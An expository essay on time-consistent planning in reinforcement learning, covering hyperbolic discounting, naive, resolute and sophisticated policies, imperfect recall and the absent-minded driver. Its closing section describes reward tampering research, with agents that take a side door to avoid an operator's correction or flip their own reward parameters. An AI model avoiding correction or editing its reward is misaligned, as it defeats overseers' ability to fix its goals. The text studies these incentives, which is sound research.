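Under exponential discounting, the optimal policy is the same whichever step we judge it from. For the gym agent it depends on the step, so "the optimal policy" is ambiguous, and Skalse and Abate define three policies that resolve this in different ways.

- A resolute policy maximises the return with the weights counted from the start of the episode, at every step. It buys the membership and exercises.
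- A naïve policy works out, at every step, the best plan with the weights counted from that step, and takes that plan's next action. It doesn't take into account that it will re-plan. It buys the membership and then goes home.
- A sophisticated policy takes, at every step, the action that is best with the weights counted from that step, given what the policy itself will do afterwards. Since it would go home from the gym, buying is worth −1, so it goes home straight away.

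The table applies the three definitions to the tasks so far, with every value judged from the first step.

| Task | Resolute | Naïve | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym, d(t) = 1/(1 + t) | Buys, exercises: 1 | Buys, goes home: −1 | Goes home: 0 |
| Courier with the corridor open, d(t) = 1/(1 + t) | Corridor: 2.67 | Locker: 2.5 | Locker: 2.5 |
| Growing reward, window of two | Waits once: 2/3 | Waits for ever: 0 | Waits once: 2/3, or cashes in at once: 1/2 |

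The courier's naïve and sophisticated policies agree because the courier has no choice to make at the depot, so foreseeing the locker doesn't help. In the gym example, an agent with foresight avoids the cost of the membership. It would also give up as much as 1 point at the start for a device that forced it to exercise later.

The growing reward has two sophisticated policies, one that cashes in at every odd step and one that cashes in at every even step. The agent should wait if it will cash in at the next step, and cash in now if it will wait at the next step, because anything later is outside the window. Lattimore and Hutter treat their setting as a game with one player for each time step, and prove that at least one sophisticated policy always exists in it. They call such a policy a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a term from game theory. But they regard the lack of a unique answer as a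 reason to discount consistently. Skalse and Abate add that choosing at random between two sophisticated policies can give a policy that isn't sophisticated.

Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the game-theoretic approach may greatly reduce the loss from inconsistency, but it can also do slightly worse than the naïve policy. Suppose an agent weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t) and can collect one prize, worth 16 at step 1, 30 at step 2, 50 at step 3 or 95 at step 4. The naïve policy waits at step 1 because the 95 is worth 23.75 from there, and waits at step 2 because the 95 is worth 31.7, more than the 30 available. At step 3 it takes the 50, because the 95 is now worth only 47.5. The sophisticated policy anticipates that choice, so at step 2 it would compare 30 with 50/2 and take the 30. At step 1 it therefore compares 16 with 30/2 and takes the 16. Valued from step 1, the naïve policy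 gets 50/3 ≈ 16.7 and the sophisticated policy gets 16, while the resolute policy gets 23.75 by waiting for the 95.

Skalse and Abate prove that in an MDP with exponential discounting, the resolute, naïve and sophisticated policies are all exactly the optimal policies, where "optimal" means best from every state. For resolute policies, this holds because moving the start of the clock multiplies every value by a power of γ. For naïve policies, it holds because every action that begins some optimal plan is an optimal action, and a policy made up only of optimal actions is optimal. For sophisticated policies, the proof uses policy iteration, a standard algorithm that evaluates a policy, changes single actions wherever that would help, and repeats. Sophisticated policies are by definition those at which the algorithm would stop, and under exponential discounting it stops only at an optimal policy.

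The gym example shows how that last step fails without exponential weights. If the policy is to go home in both places, changing only the first action to "buy" lowers its value from 0 to −1. Changing only the second to "exercise" also lowers the value from 0 to −1, judged at the gym. But changing both raises the value from 0 to +1, judged from the start, even though neither change helps alone.

Resolute policies may also need to depend on the step number. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, the agent can take 2 points now or 3 points one step later, and it may either start at this choice or reach it after two steps. If it starts there, the discounted values are 2 and 3/2, so a resolute policy takes the 2. If it arrives two steps later, they are 2/3 and 3/4, so a resolute policy waits for the 3. Since the agent's situation is otherwise the same, a policy that doesn't depend on the step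 number can't be resolute in this task. Naïve and sophisticated policies don't have this problem, since their weights restart at every step.

### Which training rule favours which policy

Skalse and Abate study these policies as models of human behaviour and don't say which training methods would produce them. One can work this out from the update that a training method makes. In a policy-gradient method, the program runs many episodes, gives each action a credit computed from the rewards that came after it, and makes actions with higher credit more likely. With a general discount function there are two natural ways to compute the credit for the action at step k, counting the first step as 0:

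credit from the start = d(k) · R_k + d(k + 1) · R_{k+1} + …

credit from the action = d(0) · R_k + d(1) · R_{k+1} + …

Here R_k is the reward for the action at step k. Suppose the gym agent buys the membership with probability p and, if it does, exercises with probability q.

With credit from the start, exercising earns −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 and going home earns 0, so training raises q. Buying earns −1 + 2q, which is positive once q exceeds one half, so training then raises p as well. The agent therefore learns the resolute policy, which is to buy and exercise. This should happen in general, because credit from the start gives the gradient of one fixed score for the whole episode.

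When credit is counted from the time of the action, exercising has a credit of −16 + 30/2 = −1, so training lowers q. The credit for buying is still −1 + 2q, because the two rules coincide at step 0. If q starts above one half, p may rise at first, but it falls once q drops below one half and the credit for buying becomes negative. The agent ends up going home at once, which is the sophisticated policy. In general, such updates settle only where no available action has a higher credit than the actions the agent takes, given how it currently behaves afterwards. This is Skalse and Abate's definition of a sophisticated policy, at least for the situations that the agent still visits.

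Their existence proof gives an independent check by constructing a sophisticated policy backwards. It fixes the best action first in the states from which the episode must end soonest, then in earlier states, restarting the weights each time. In the gym example, this procedure first selects going home once the membership is bought, and then selects not buying it. Training with credit from the action reaches the same policy.

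These are only tendencies. With credit from the start, if q begins well below one half, p may fall almost to zero before q rises. The agent then rarely has a membership, so it gets almost no practice at choosing whether to exercise, and it can keep staying at home even though buying and exercising would score higher.

A naïve policy arises most naturally from planning during the episode. The program searches ahead from its current position, takes the first action of the best plan, and then searches again with the discount weights restarted. The window-of-two agent works this way.

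Under exponential discounting, the two credits for an action at step k differ only by the factor γ^k. This factor scales the credit of every alternative at that step equally, so it doesn't affect which is best there. Many actor-critic programs leave it out, which can matter when one network has to trade off performance between states. But leaving out the factor doesn't cause the reversal in the gym, whatever the value of the constant γ.

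### Weights that are almost consistent

A computer stores γ^t with rounding errors, so strictly speaking its discounting is never quite consistent. Lattimore and Hutter bound the damage. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let D(j, k) be the sum, over all dates from the later of steps j and k onward, of the absolute differences between the weights used at step j and those used at step k. Compare an agent that re-plans at every step with one that follows the best plan made at step 1, both judged by the weights of step 1. The re-planning agent loses at most

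ε + D(1, t) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(t − 1, t),

where t is the first step from which the best original plan expects at most ε more. They state this without proof, for lack of space, but they do prove that it is nearly as tight as it could be, by constructing a task in which the loss comes close to the bound.

One application is to programs that search a fixed number of steps ahead, H, and discount exponentially within that window. Each time the window moves forward one step, the only change is that one new reward enters at the far edge, with weight γ^(k+H) at step k. Summing these changes gives a bound of about 2γ^(H+1)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and H = 50, the bound is only 0.09, compared with a largest possible return of about 9, because rewards just beyond the window would be heavily discounted anyway.

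If rewards inside the window are not discounted, each new reward enters with full weight. Each D(k, k + 1) is then 1, so the bound grows by 1 with every step and rules nothing out. This is expected, because such an agent can postpone its reward forever. The bound is also uninformative for the hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + t). When the clock advances one step, the weight of a reward now n steps away rises from 1/(n + 2) to 1/(n + 1), and these increases also sum to 1 over all n. The theorem therefore gives useful bounds for rounding errors and long discounted searches, but not for hyperbolic agents.

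### Objectives with different discount rates

An agent can also end up with inconsistent weights when it discounts every part of its objective exponentially. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that chooses each day to work or play. Play earns 0.5 on a play objective with γ = 0.5, and work earns 0.3 on a work objective with γ = 0.9. The agent adds the two returns.

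| Plan | Total from today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for exactly one day. The next day the agent faces the same four totals, so it plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this is unavoidable when the objectives have different discount factors and a few conditions hold. Each objective, and the combination, must satisfy the axioms of expected utility and dynamic consistency. If all the objectives are indifferent between two options, the combination must be too. Each objective must affect the combination, and the method of combining them must work for any objectives. An older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, plus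 a constant. Before an action, objective i values what follows at γᵢVᵢ′, where Vᵢ′ is its value after the action. The combination therefore ranks continuations by w₁γ₁V₁′ + w₂γ₂V₂′ before the action and by w₁V₁′ + w₂V₂′ after it. If V₁′ and V₂′ can vary independently, these rankings agree only when γ₁ = γ₂.

Pitis solves this by letting the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies the weight on each objective by that objective's discount factor, so after one day play has weight 0.5 and work 0.9. Working for ever is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while one more day of play followed by work is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent starts working as planned. The agent must store one extra number per objective, and the reward for playing today depends on what it has already done. Skalse and Abate call this kind of policy resolute.

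Pitis doesn't think an agent should always want to be fully consistent. Such an agent always acts on the preferences it had at the first step, and he argues that the present generation shouldn't have to carry out the preferences of its ancestors. As a compromise, he proposes that the agent mix the weights it has carried forward with fresh ones, in proportions η and 1 − η. In his example, the agent's preference shifts gradually over ten steps towards playing once every ten days.

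With η = 1, the agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 as valued from the first day. With η = 0, it re-plans from scratch each day, plays for five days before settling into the new routine, and gets 2.635. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 days, and then follows its new preferences, which is worth 3.105. In this example, the agent can give up strict consistency and lose only 3% of the value of its first-day plan.

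The result also explains why hyperbolic discounting is time-inconsistent. The weight 1/(1 + t) is the average of γ^t over all γ between 0 and 1, so the hyperbolic objective is an average of exponential objectives with different discount factors. As the delay grows, the objectives with smaller γ contribute a shrinking share of the weight. Measuring delay from a later time restores that share, so the agent's preferences can change.

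### Experiments with learned agents

The hyperbolic agent that Fedus and colleagues built in 2019 uses this average. According to Moghimi and colleagues, it learns value functions for several exponential discount factors at once, adds them with suitable weights, and picks the action with the highest total.

In the gym example, if each value function is computed for the later behaviour that is best under its own γ, then at the start those with γ above 8/15 are based on exercising and the others on going home. The average value of buying is about 1.76, although no actual plan is worth more than 1. At the gym, the average value of exercising is −1, so the agent goes home after paying for the membership, as the naïve policy does.

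Moghimi and colleagues call the method practically effective but theoretically incoherent, since the agent pursues an objective that resets at every step. Their own method attaches the weights to dates. For an agent that cares only about the expected return, the value of an action a in state s at step t is

Q_t(s, a) = R(s, a) + (d(t + 1)/d(t)) · max over a′ of Q_{t+1}(s′, a′),

or its average, if chance affects the next state s′. In the gym the discount factor is 1/2 for the first step and 2/3 for the second. Exercising is worth −16 + (2/3) × 30 = 4 at the gym, buying is worth −1 + 4/2 = 1 at the start, and the agent carries out its plan. For tasks without an end, hyperbolic weights cause a technical problem, because d(t + 1)/d(t) approaches 1 and the usual convergence proof no longer works. Moghimi and colleagues therefore cap the ratio below 1, which makes the discounting exponential from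 some point on.

They compared the two approaches on 50 Atari games, leaving out five especially hard ones, such as Montezuma's Revenge. Both approaches used the same network design and hyperbolic weights, with 40 million frames of play per run and three runs per game. The agent with weights attached to dates had a higher mean return in 39 of the 50 games, with a mean improvement of 39.9% and a median improvement of 18.1%.

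Part of this improvement came from giving the consistent agent the step number. When Moghimi and colleagues gave it to the inconsistent agent as well, the improvement shrank to a mean of 15.7% and a median of 8.0%, with 33 wins in 50 games. These smaller numbers are the fairer estimate of what the consistent objective contributes. Three runs per game are few, and the comparison is between two hyperbolic agents. The researchers explicitly do not claim to beat standard exponential agents.

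In their other main experiment, an agent invests its wealth and can buy an early goal halfway through for 100 and a late goal at the end for 150. The late goal gives twice as much satisfaction as the early one. They trained agents with either of two exponential discount factors or the hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + 0.05t), then used 10,000 simulated episodes to estimate how often each agent reached each goal.

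| Periods | Discounting | Reached early goal | Reached late goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | γ = 1 | 23.7% | 77.2% |
| 10 | γ = 0.99 | 25.7% | 73.5% |
| 10 | hyperbolic | 28.3% | 73.7% |
| 30 | γ = 1 | 22.8% | 73.7% |
| 30 | γ = 0.99 | 27.5% | 69.8% |
| 30 | hyperbolic | 43.8% | 58.7% |

Moghimi and colleagues describe the shift towards the early goal as a preference reversal that exponential discounting fails to capture. This claim is too strong, because in either task alone an exponential agent with a suitable γ would give the two goals the same relative weight as the hyperbolic agent does. In the 30-period task, the hyperbolic weights make the late goal count 0.70 times as much as the early one, which corresponds to γ ≈ 0.976. In the 10-period task the ratio is 0.83, which corresponds to γ ≈ 0.964, so no single γ matches both tasks. The hyperbolic agent is more impatient than the agents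 with γ = 1 and γ = 0.99, but it is resolute, meaning it never reverses a plan within an episode, because its weights are attached to dates in the episode rather than to delays from the current period.

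## Partial observability and limited memory

An agent that discounts exponentially and pursues a fixed objective may still want to abandon its plan if it forgets some of what it has observed or done. Partial observability does not break time consistency as long as the agent remembers its past observations and actions.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, at each step instead of the state. Several states may produce the same observation.

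### Planning over beliefs

Suppose the courier reaches the junction and cannot see whether the corridor is open, but knows there is a 0.8 chance that it is. The locker still earns 5, while the corridor earns 8 one step later if it is open and nothing if it is blocked. The courier can also use one step to take a camera reading that is right 90% of the time.

With γ = 0.9, walking straight into the corridor is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 8 = 5.76. If the robot uses the camera first, it gets the reading "open" with probability 0.74. It is then 97% sure that the corridor is open, and entering is worth about 7.0. If the reading is "blocked", the chance that the corridor is open drops to 31%, and the locker, worth 5, is the better choice. Using the camera first is worth 0.9 × (0.74 × 7.0 + 0.26 × 5), or about 5.84, so the robot looks first.

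These percentages are the robot's belief, a probability for each possible state given everything it has observed and done. If an agent with belief b takes action a and then observes o, Bayes' rule gives its new belief:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) · Σ over s of P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. The new belief depends only on b, a and o. The belief also determines the expected reward of each action and the probability of each observation. Beliefs therefore behave like the states of an ordinary MDP in which the agent always knows its current state. The replacement argument applies to this MDP unchanged, so an optimal policy over beliefs is time-consistent.

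If the camera wrongly reads "blocked", someone standing in the open corridor would tell the robot to come through. This isn't time inconsistency, because when the robot re-optimises with the information it has, it still chooses the locker, as planned.

Game theorists state the same result in terms of memory. An agent has perfect recall if, at each choice, it remembers its earlier choices and the situations in which it made them. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, cite as a well-known result that under perfect recall a strategy is optimal if and only if it is time-consistent.

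Planning with beliefs is difficult, though. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) criticized methods that estimate the hidden state because they usually assume that the designer knows how many states there are, and because even a finite number of states can produce a continuum of beliefs to search. The paper instead studied reactive policies, which choose actions from the current observation alone, without memory. An optimal policy of this kind is not guaranteed to be time consistent.

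### Two states that look the same

An undiscounted task has two states, X and Y, that look identical to the agent. The agent starts in Y and moves to X whichever action it takes, and the task ends after X. Action R earns 1 in Y and nothing in X, while action L earns 0.8 in X and nothing in Y.

A reactive policy that plays R with probability p has an expected return of p + 0.8(1 − p). This is highest at p = 1, so the best reactive policy always plays R and has a return of 1. But from X onward, R yields 0 and L yields 0.8, so a policy re-optimised from X plays L.

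Splicing the two policies, as the replacement argument requires, would give "R first, then L", which is worth 1.8, but no reactive policy can do that. A step counter makes it possible and restores consistency, since "R at step 1, L at step 2" is best from the start and L at step 2 is best from X. The counter is enough here because the observation never varies and the agent's actions don't affect where it goes, so a full memory would give the agent no more information than the step number. In other tasks the agent would need to remember more. An agent built on a language model can lose information it needs when it has to replace its earlier text with a summary.

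The agent can't tell when it has reached X. The advice to switch policies comes from someone who can, such as an engineer who restarts training from X and gets a different policy.

If episodes begin in Y with probability q and in X otherwise, always choosing R earns q on average. Always choosing L earns 0.8, because every episode passes through X once. R is therefore the better policy only when q is above 0.8. In an MDP with visible states, a single policy is best from every state, so it is optimal for any starting distribution. There may be no such policy among reactive policies, and then the best one depends on where episodes start. Re-optimising partway through an episode amounts to solving the problem for a new starting distribution, so the answer can change.

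Singh and colleagues prove more generally that a POMDP need not have a fixed reactive policy that gives the highest value to every observation at once, or even to every hidden state. Changing the policy changes both the value of each state and how often the agent is in each state when it sees a given observation, so raising the value of one observation can lower the value of another.

Confusing just two states can cause an arbitrarily large loss. In another of their examples, action A earns +1 in one state and moves the agent to the other, where B earns +1 and moves it back. The wrong action earns −1 and leaves the agent where it is. If γ = 0.9 and the task never ends, the returns are as follows.

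| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Sees the state and always acts correctly | 10 |
| Alternates A and B, starting with the wrong one | 8 |
| Reactive, tosses a fair coin at each step | 0 |
| Reactive, always the same action, starting in the right state | −8 |

The reactive agent does better here by randomising. With perfect recall, it would never need to randomise, because some deterministic plan always does at least as well as any randomised one.

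Singh and colleagues propose defining the optimal reactive policy by weighting each observation by how often the agent encounters it, which they show is equivalent to maximising the average reward per step. If a task never ends and the agent keeps returning to every state whatever its policy, that average doesn't depend on the starting state. Re-optimising later then gives the same answer, so this objective is time-consistent for such tasks. Singh and colleagues concede that their definition is somewhat arbitrary, and it doesn't help with tasks like Y and X, which end after two steps.

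### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example is about what a forgetful agent should conclude for itself. A man in a bar plans his drive home. If he leaves the highway at the first intersection, he ends up in a disastrous area (payoff 0). If he leaves at the second, he gets home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The intersections look the same, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

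If he can't randomise, his best plan is to continue at every intersection, for a payoff of 1. Suppose instead that he continues with probability p each time. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

He then reaches an intersection, as he knew he would. Under his plan he always comes to the first intersection, and comes to the second two-thirds of the time. Over many trips, the share of his intersections that are first ones is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5, so he puts a probability of 3/5 on being at the first. If he reconsiders p for the rest of the journey, he maximises

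(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p)

The second bracket is his payoff if he is already at the second intersection. His expected payoff is now highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 under his original plan. He has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences haven't changed, yet he wants to continue with half the probability he had planned. Calculated at the bar, his expected payoff from p = 1/3 was only 1.

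Piccione and Rubinstein find that the only time-consistent strategy under this kind of review is to continue with probability 4/9. Its expected payoff, calculated at the bar, is 32/27, or about 1.19, which is lower than the best strategy's.

### Holding the other intersection fixed

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the bar and at the intersection differ but do not conflict. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, quote them as saying that the driver can determine his action where he is "and not at the other intersection". He should therefore treat his behaviour at the other intersection as given.

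Suppose it is given that he continues there with probability 2/3.

- If he exits now, he gets 0 with probability 3/5 and 4 with probability 2/5, which averages 1.6.
- If he continues now, then with probability 3/5 he goes on to the second intersection, where his plan is worth (1/3) × 4 + (2/3) × 1 = 2. With probability 2/5 he is at the second already and reaches the motel. The average is (3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 1.6.

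He is indifferent, so he has no reason to leave the plan.

The calculations differ because one of them double counts. When the driver reconsiders p for the whole remaining journey, the first bracket already includes the effect of the new p at the second intersection, and the second bracket includes it again. Aumann and colleagues count each choice once, in proportion to how often the driver faces it. The same difference arises in the task with Y and X. When an agent that always plays R reconsiders, it is equally likely to be in either state. If it reconsiders its rule for the current action and all later ones, always L is worth 0.8 and always R is worth 0.5, so it would switch. If it reconsiders only the current action, R is worth 0.5 and L is worth 0.4, so it stays with R.

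Their test is the one that defines a sophisticated policy. In the gym example, such a policy differed from the resolute one because the discount weights restarted. In the driver's problem, one objective applies throughout, and the resolute plan also passes the test. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every optimal strategy in a decision problem with imperfect recall passes it. However, a strategy can pass without being optimal. For example, an agent that forgets its first move might get 2 for choosing right twice, 1 for choosing left twice and 0 for a mixture. It can settle on left twice, since changing either choice alone would reduce its payoff to 0.

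Piccione and Rubinstein accept the arithmetic but ask what "mysterious psychic process" would make the driver believe that a change of mind now is a one-off, when he will face identical circumstances at the next intersection and presumably reason the same way. They also think the paradox is strongest for a driver who can't randomise. Neither of his possible rules passes the test of Aumann and colleagues. If his rule is to continue, he should exit, which raises his expected payoff from 1 to 2. If his rule is to exit, he must be at the first intersection and should continue, which raises his payoff from 0 to 4.

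They offer a variant in which the driver can control what he does later. A program computes his strategy at each intersection, and he can press a key to replace it with one that continues with some other probability from then on. If he believes he would have declined to press the key at any earlier intersection, replacing the program looks worthwhile. But if his rule is to press the key, he would have pressed it at the first intersection and would not be asked again. Being asked would then tell him that he is at the first intersection, where the best probability of continuing is 2/3, so he would no longer have a reason to switch.

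Nobody in this exchange disputes which plan is best from the bar, and Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to it obviously the right rule of behaviour. A forum post also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver* asks why the driver shouldn't simply remember or recompute that plan at each intersection and follow it, and notes that this works even when he can't randomise. However, he then never uses the probability of being at the first intersection, even though it seems relevant.

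The driver can also keep both the probability and the plan. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes a driver who takes his current choice as evidence that he makes the same choice at every intersection, past and future, and who counts each trip once, however many intersections it includes. Every trip reaches at least one intersection, so his calculation there is the same as at the bar, and he continues with probability 2/3. The best plan also passes this test, which is stricter than the test of Aumann and colleagues.

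The driver's valuation still rises, from 4/3 at the bar to 1.6 at the intersection. The rise comes from how trips are counted, not from another inconsistency. Longer trips include more intersections, so they get more weight when he evaluates his plan at an intersection. Aumann and colleagues isolate the effect in *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), where a passenger rides in a car that continues with probability 1/2 at each of two identical intersections. At the start, he puts a probability of 1/4 on the car passing both. At an intersection, he puts it at 1/3. He would therefore refuse a $30 ticket at the start that pays $100 if the car passes both, but buy it at an intersection. He can foresee this, and his best plan from the start is to refuse the ticket there and buy one at every intersection, for an average gain of $5.

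### Forgetting what chance did

The driver cannot tell two points on one road apart, an extreme kind of forgetting that Piccione and Rubinstein call absentmindedness. They show that inconsistency can arise without it. In a case like theirs, with simple numbers, a coin toss sends a traveller down a left or a right road, and he sees which. He can stop, for a reward of 2 on the left road or 0 on the right, or go on to a gate. By then he has forgotten which road he took and must guess it. A correct guess earns a reward of 3 if he came by the left road and 4 if he came by the right, and a wrong guess earns nothing.

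His best plan is to stop on the left road, continue on the right road, and guess "right" at the gate, for an average payoff of 3. Once he finds himself on the left road, he would prefer to continue and guess "left", which gives 3 instead of 2. But he will not remember this change of plan at the gate, so he will guess "right" as originally planned.

Whether the traveller can profit from re-planning depends on whether he can still carry out a decision after forgetting the information behind it. Piccione and Rubinstein give the example of a field officer who can't describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can send an order to fire. But if the traveller can send himself such an order, he could have planned on it from the start and continued along both roads, for an average of 3.5. The reversal appears only when the agent can do something while re-planning that it could not do while planning.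 Piccione and Rubinstein also prove that some forgetting is harmless. Roughly, if an agent is not absentminded and forgets only its own choices, never what it learned about chance, a strategy is optimal exactly when it is time-consistent.

### What training converges to

Tewolde and colleagues connect the driver's problem to learning. With imperfect recall, the expected return is a polynomial in the action probabilities, such as 4p − 3p² for the driver. They show that the slope of this polynomial with respect to the probability of an action in a given situation equals the expected number of visits to that situation times the value of taking the action once and otherwise following the policy.

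If the driver continues with probability p = 1/2, he passes 1.5 intersections per trip on average, and any intersection he reaches is the first with probability 2/3. Continuing once is then worth 2 and exiting is worth 4/3. The difference multiplied by 1.5 is 1, which equals the slope of his expected payoff, 4p − 3p², at p = 1/2.

A policy-gradient method follows this slope, so it makes the comparison that Aumann and colleagues recommend and stops only where that comparison gives no reason to change. For the driver, any starting value of p strictly between 0 and 1 leads to 2/3. The method has no step that reconsiders p for the rest of the journey, so it doesn't move to 1/3 or 4/9.

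In other problems, a learner can settle on a worse strategy. In one example from Tewolde and colleagues, the agent earns 5 by choosing L, then R in a situation that looks the same, and then X in a third. It earns 1 by choosing R at once and then Y. Mixing L and R equally and then choosing X is worth 5/4 on average. A learner that has settled on R and Y loses by moving a little towards L, X or both, so it stays there. Finding the best strategy is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time. With perfect recall, a single agent's problem can be solved efficiently. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) extends the class of imperfect-recall problems that can also be solved efficiently.

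Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, tested algorithms on 61 such problems. Some model safety tests in which an AI agent must not be able to tell a simulation from real use, and so must also forget whether it has been in a simulation before. A commercial solver that guarantees the best answer failed on all but tiny problems. Projected gradient descent, which follows the slope of the expected reward, handled much larger ones. Regret matching, which favours actions that would have done better than its choices so far, was usually faster by orders of magnitude and found solutions at least as good. Both methods look only for strategies that no single change of action would improve. The gain from better memory can be arbitrarily large, according to Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*.

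Value-based methods, by contrast, learn a value for each action and favor the action with the highest value. Q-learning, the standard example, estimates an action's value as its immediate reward plus the best learned value at the next observation. In an MDP, it learns the correct values however the agent explores, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Singh and colleagues show that in a POMDP, the learned values depend on how the agent explores.

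In the driver's problem, for example, suppose the driver explores by continuing with probability c, and the learner stores one value for "exit" and one for "continue" because the intersections look alike. The learned policy is to always exit if c > 1/3 and to always continue if c < 1/3. With c = 2/3, exiting has a learned value of (2/5) × 4 = 1.6 and continuing has a value of (3/5) × 1.6 + (2/5) × 1 = 1.36, so the learned policy exits and earns 0. With c = 1/5, exiting has a value of about 0.67 and continuing has a value of 1, so the learned policy continues and earns 1.

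If the driver explores by mostly doing what currently looks best, learning to exit lowers c, which makes continuing look better, which raises c again. A learner that adjusts gradually will hover around c = 1/3, where both learned values and the actual average payoff are 1, compared with a payoff of 4/3 for the policy-gradient learner. The learned value of continuing is far too low there. Continuing once is really worth 2.5, because continuing from the first intersection always leads to the second, where the driver's prospects are good. The learner instead uses the value of an average intersection.

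Bell and colleagues (2021) studied a wider class of problems, in which rewards or transitions depend directly on the agent's policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports their result that value-based learners can converge only to ratifiable policies, and may miss the optimal one. A policy is ratifiable if its actions are the best ones given that the agent follows it. For the driver, neither always exiting nor always continuing is ratifiable, so a learner that always picks the action with the highest value cannot converge.

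Some of this damage comes from basing one estimate on another. Singh and colleagues note that in tasks that end, crediting each observation with the total reward that followed it gives correct values for a fixed policy. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that Q-learning often performs poorly when the state is hidden, while methods that rely more on the total reward often find good memoryless policies.

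## Reward functions that change during an episode

Operators often correct an agent partway through a task by changing its reward function. Time consistency is guaranteed only for a fixed objective, so whether the guarantee still holds after the correction depends on which reward function the agent uses to evaluate future outcomes.

### Reward received or reward as judged now

Suppose the courier starts with a faulty reward rule that gives 8 points for taking the parcel to the north office and none for the south office, where its operators want the parcel to go. If the courier leaves through the front hall, a clerk will replace the rule with one that gives 5 points for the south office and none for the north. If it leaves by the side door, it loses 1 point but avoids the clerk. Either way, it then makes its delivery, and rewards are not discounted.

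One kind of courier maximises the reward it will actually receive. If the state includes the rule in force and the transition probabilities include the clerk's correction, the problem is an ordinary MDP and the Bellman guarantee holds. The courier compares 5 points for the front hall with 8 − 1 = 7 for the side door, takes the side door, and never has a reason to reconsider. But it has an incentive to influence which rule is in force. If the corrected rule gave 10 points for the south office, it would go to the clerk willingly, and if it could edit the rule itself, it would increase every reward.

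A current-reward agent instead judges the whole future by its current rule. Its objective rewards the north office when it is at the depot and the south office after it meets the clerk, so its plans can conflict. As with hyperbolic discounting, the agent may or may not foresee the change. A courier that anticipates it, like a sophisticated policy, values the front hall at 0 because it would end up going south. One that ignores it, like a naïve policy, values the front hall at 8 because it assumes it will still go north.

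| Courier | Route | Delivers to | Points by the first rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward received | Side door | North | 7 |
| Current-reward, anticipates the change | Side door | North | 7 |
| Current-reward, ignores the change | Front hall | South | 0 |
| Resolute, keeps the first rule for good | Front hall | North | 8 |

The resolute courier doesn't avoid the clerk, because a new rule doesn't change what it does. The courier that ignores the change when planning is the only one that delivers the parcel where the operators want it, and the only one that departs from its original plan.

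### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give a general model of this situation, an MDP with a modifiable reward function. It adds two items to the usual list: the rule θ_t that the agent's reward program uses at step t, and the rule θ* that the designers intended. The next rule depends at random on the current rule, the intended rule, the state and the action, so the model covers both the user's corrections and the agent's interference. The difference between the two kinds of agent is then a single subscript:

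standard agent: maximise the sum over t of R(S_t; θ_t)

current-reward agent at step k: maximise the sum over t of R(S_t; θ_k)

Their example is a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves one square at a time. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its reward at each step is

θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

Each parameter is +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds and no rocks, but the agent starts with the signs reversed. A user stands in its path, and if the agent walks over the user's square, both parameters take their intended values. Stepping on either of two other squares flips one parameter, a different one for each square. Everitt and colleagues work out what an optimal agent of each kind does.

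- The standard agent changes the parameters so that both are +1, and then collects rocks and diamonds alike.
- The current-reward agent that anticipates the change keeps away from the user and from the parameter squares, and gathers rocks.
- The current-reward agent that ignores the change neither avoids the user nor touches the parameter squares. It walks over the user's square on its way, and gathers diamonds.

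The last result depends on where the user stands. An agent that ignores changes to its rule has no reason to avoid or seek a correction, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would go on gathering rocks. Late corrections also create extra work, since an agent that has already pushed rocks into the goal area may have to remove them to make room for diamonds.

The standard agent solves its MDP perfectly, and in that MDP the parameter squares are like any other squares on the board. Its behaviour counts as tampering only because the designers regard those squares as the reward function and assumed that the agent would leave them alone. Everitt and colleagues therefore point out that nobody can identify tampering from an ordinary MDP.

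### Three assumptions

The general claims behind the example rest on causal diagrams, in which arrows run from each quantity to the quantities it can influence. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to a reward it cares about. For the agent that anticipates changes, the chain runs from its current action to the next reward function, then to its next action, a later state, and the later reward as judged by the present reward function. For the agent that ignores changes, the chain breaks because the agent chooses as if the present reward function would also select its future actions. A missing chain proves that the agent has no such reason, but an agent may lack the reason even when the chain exists.

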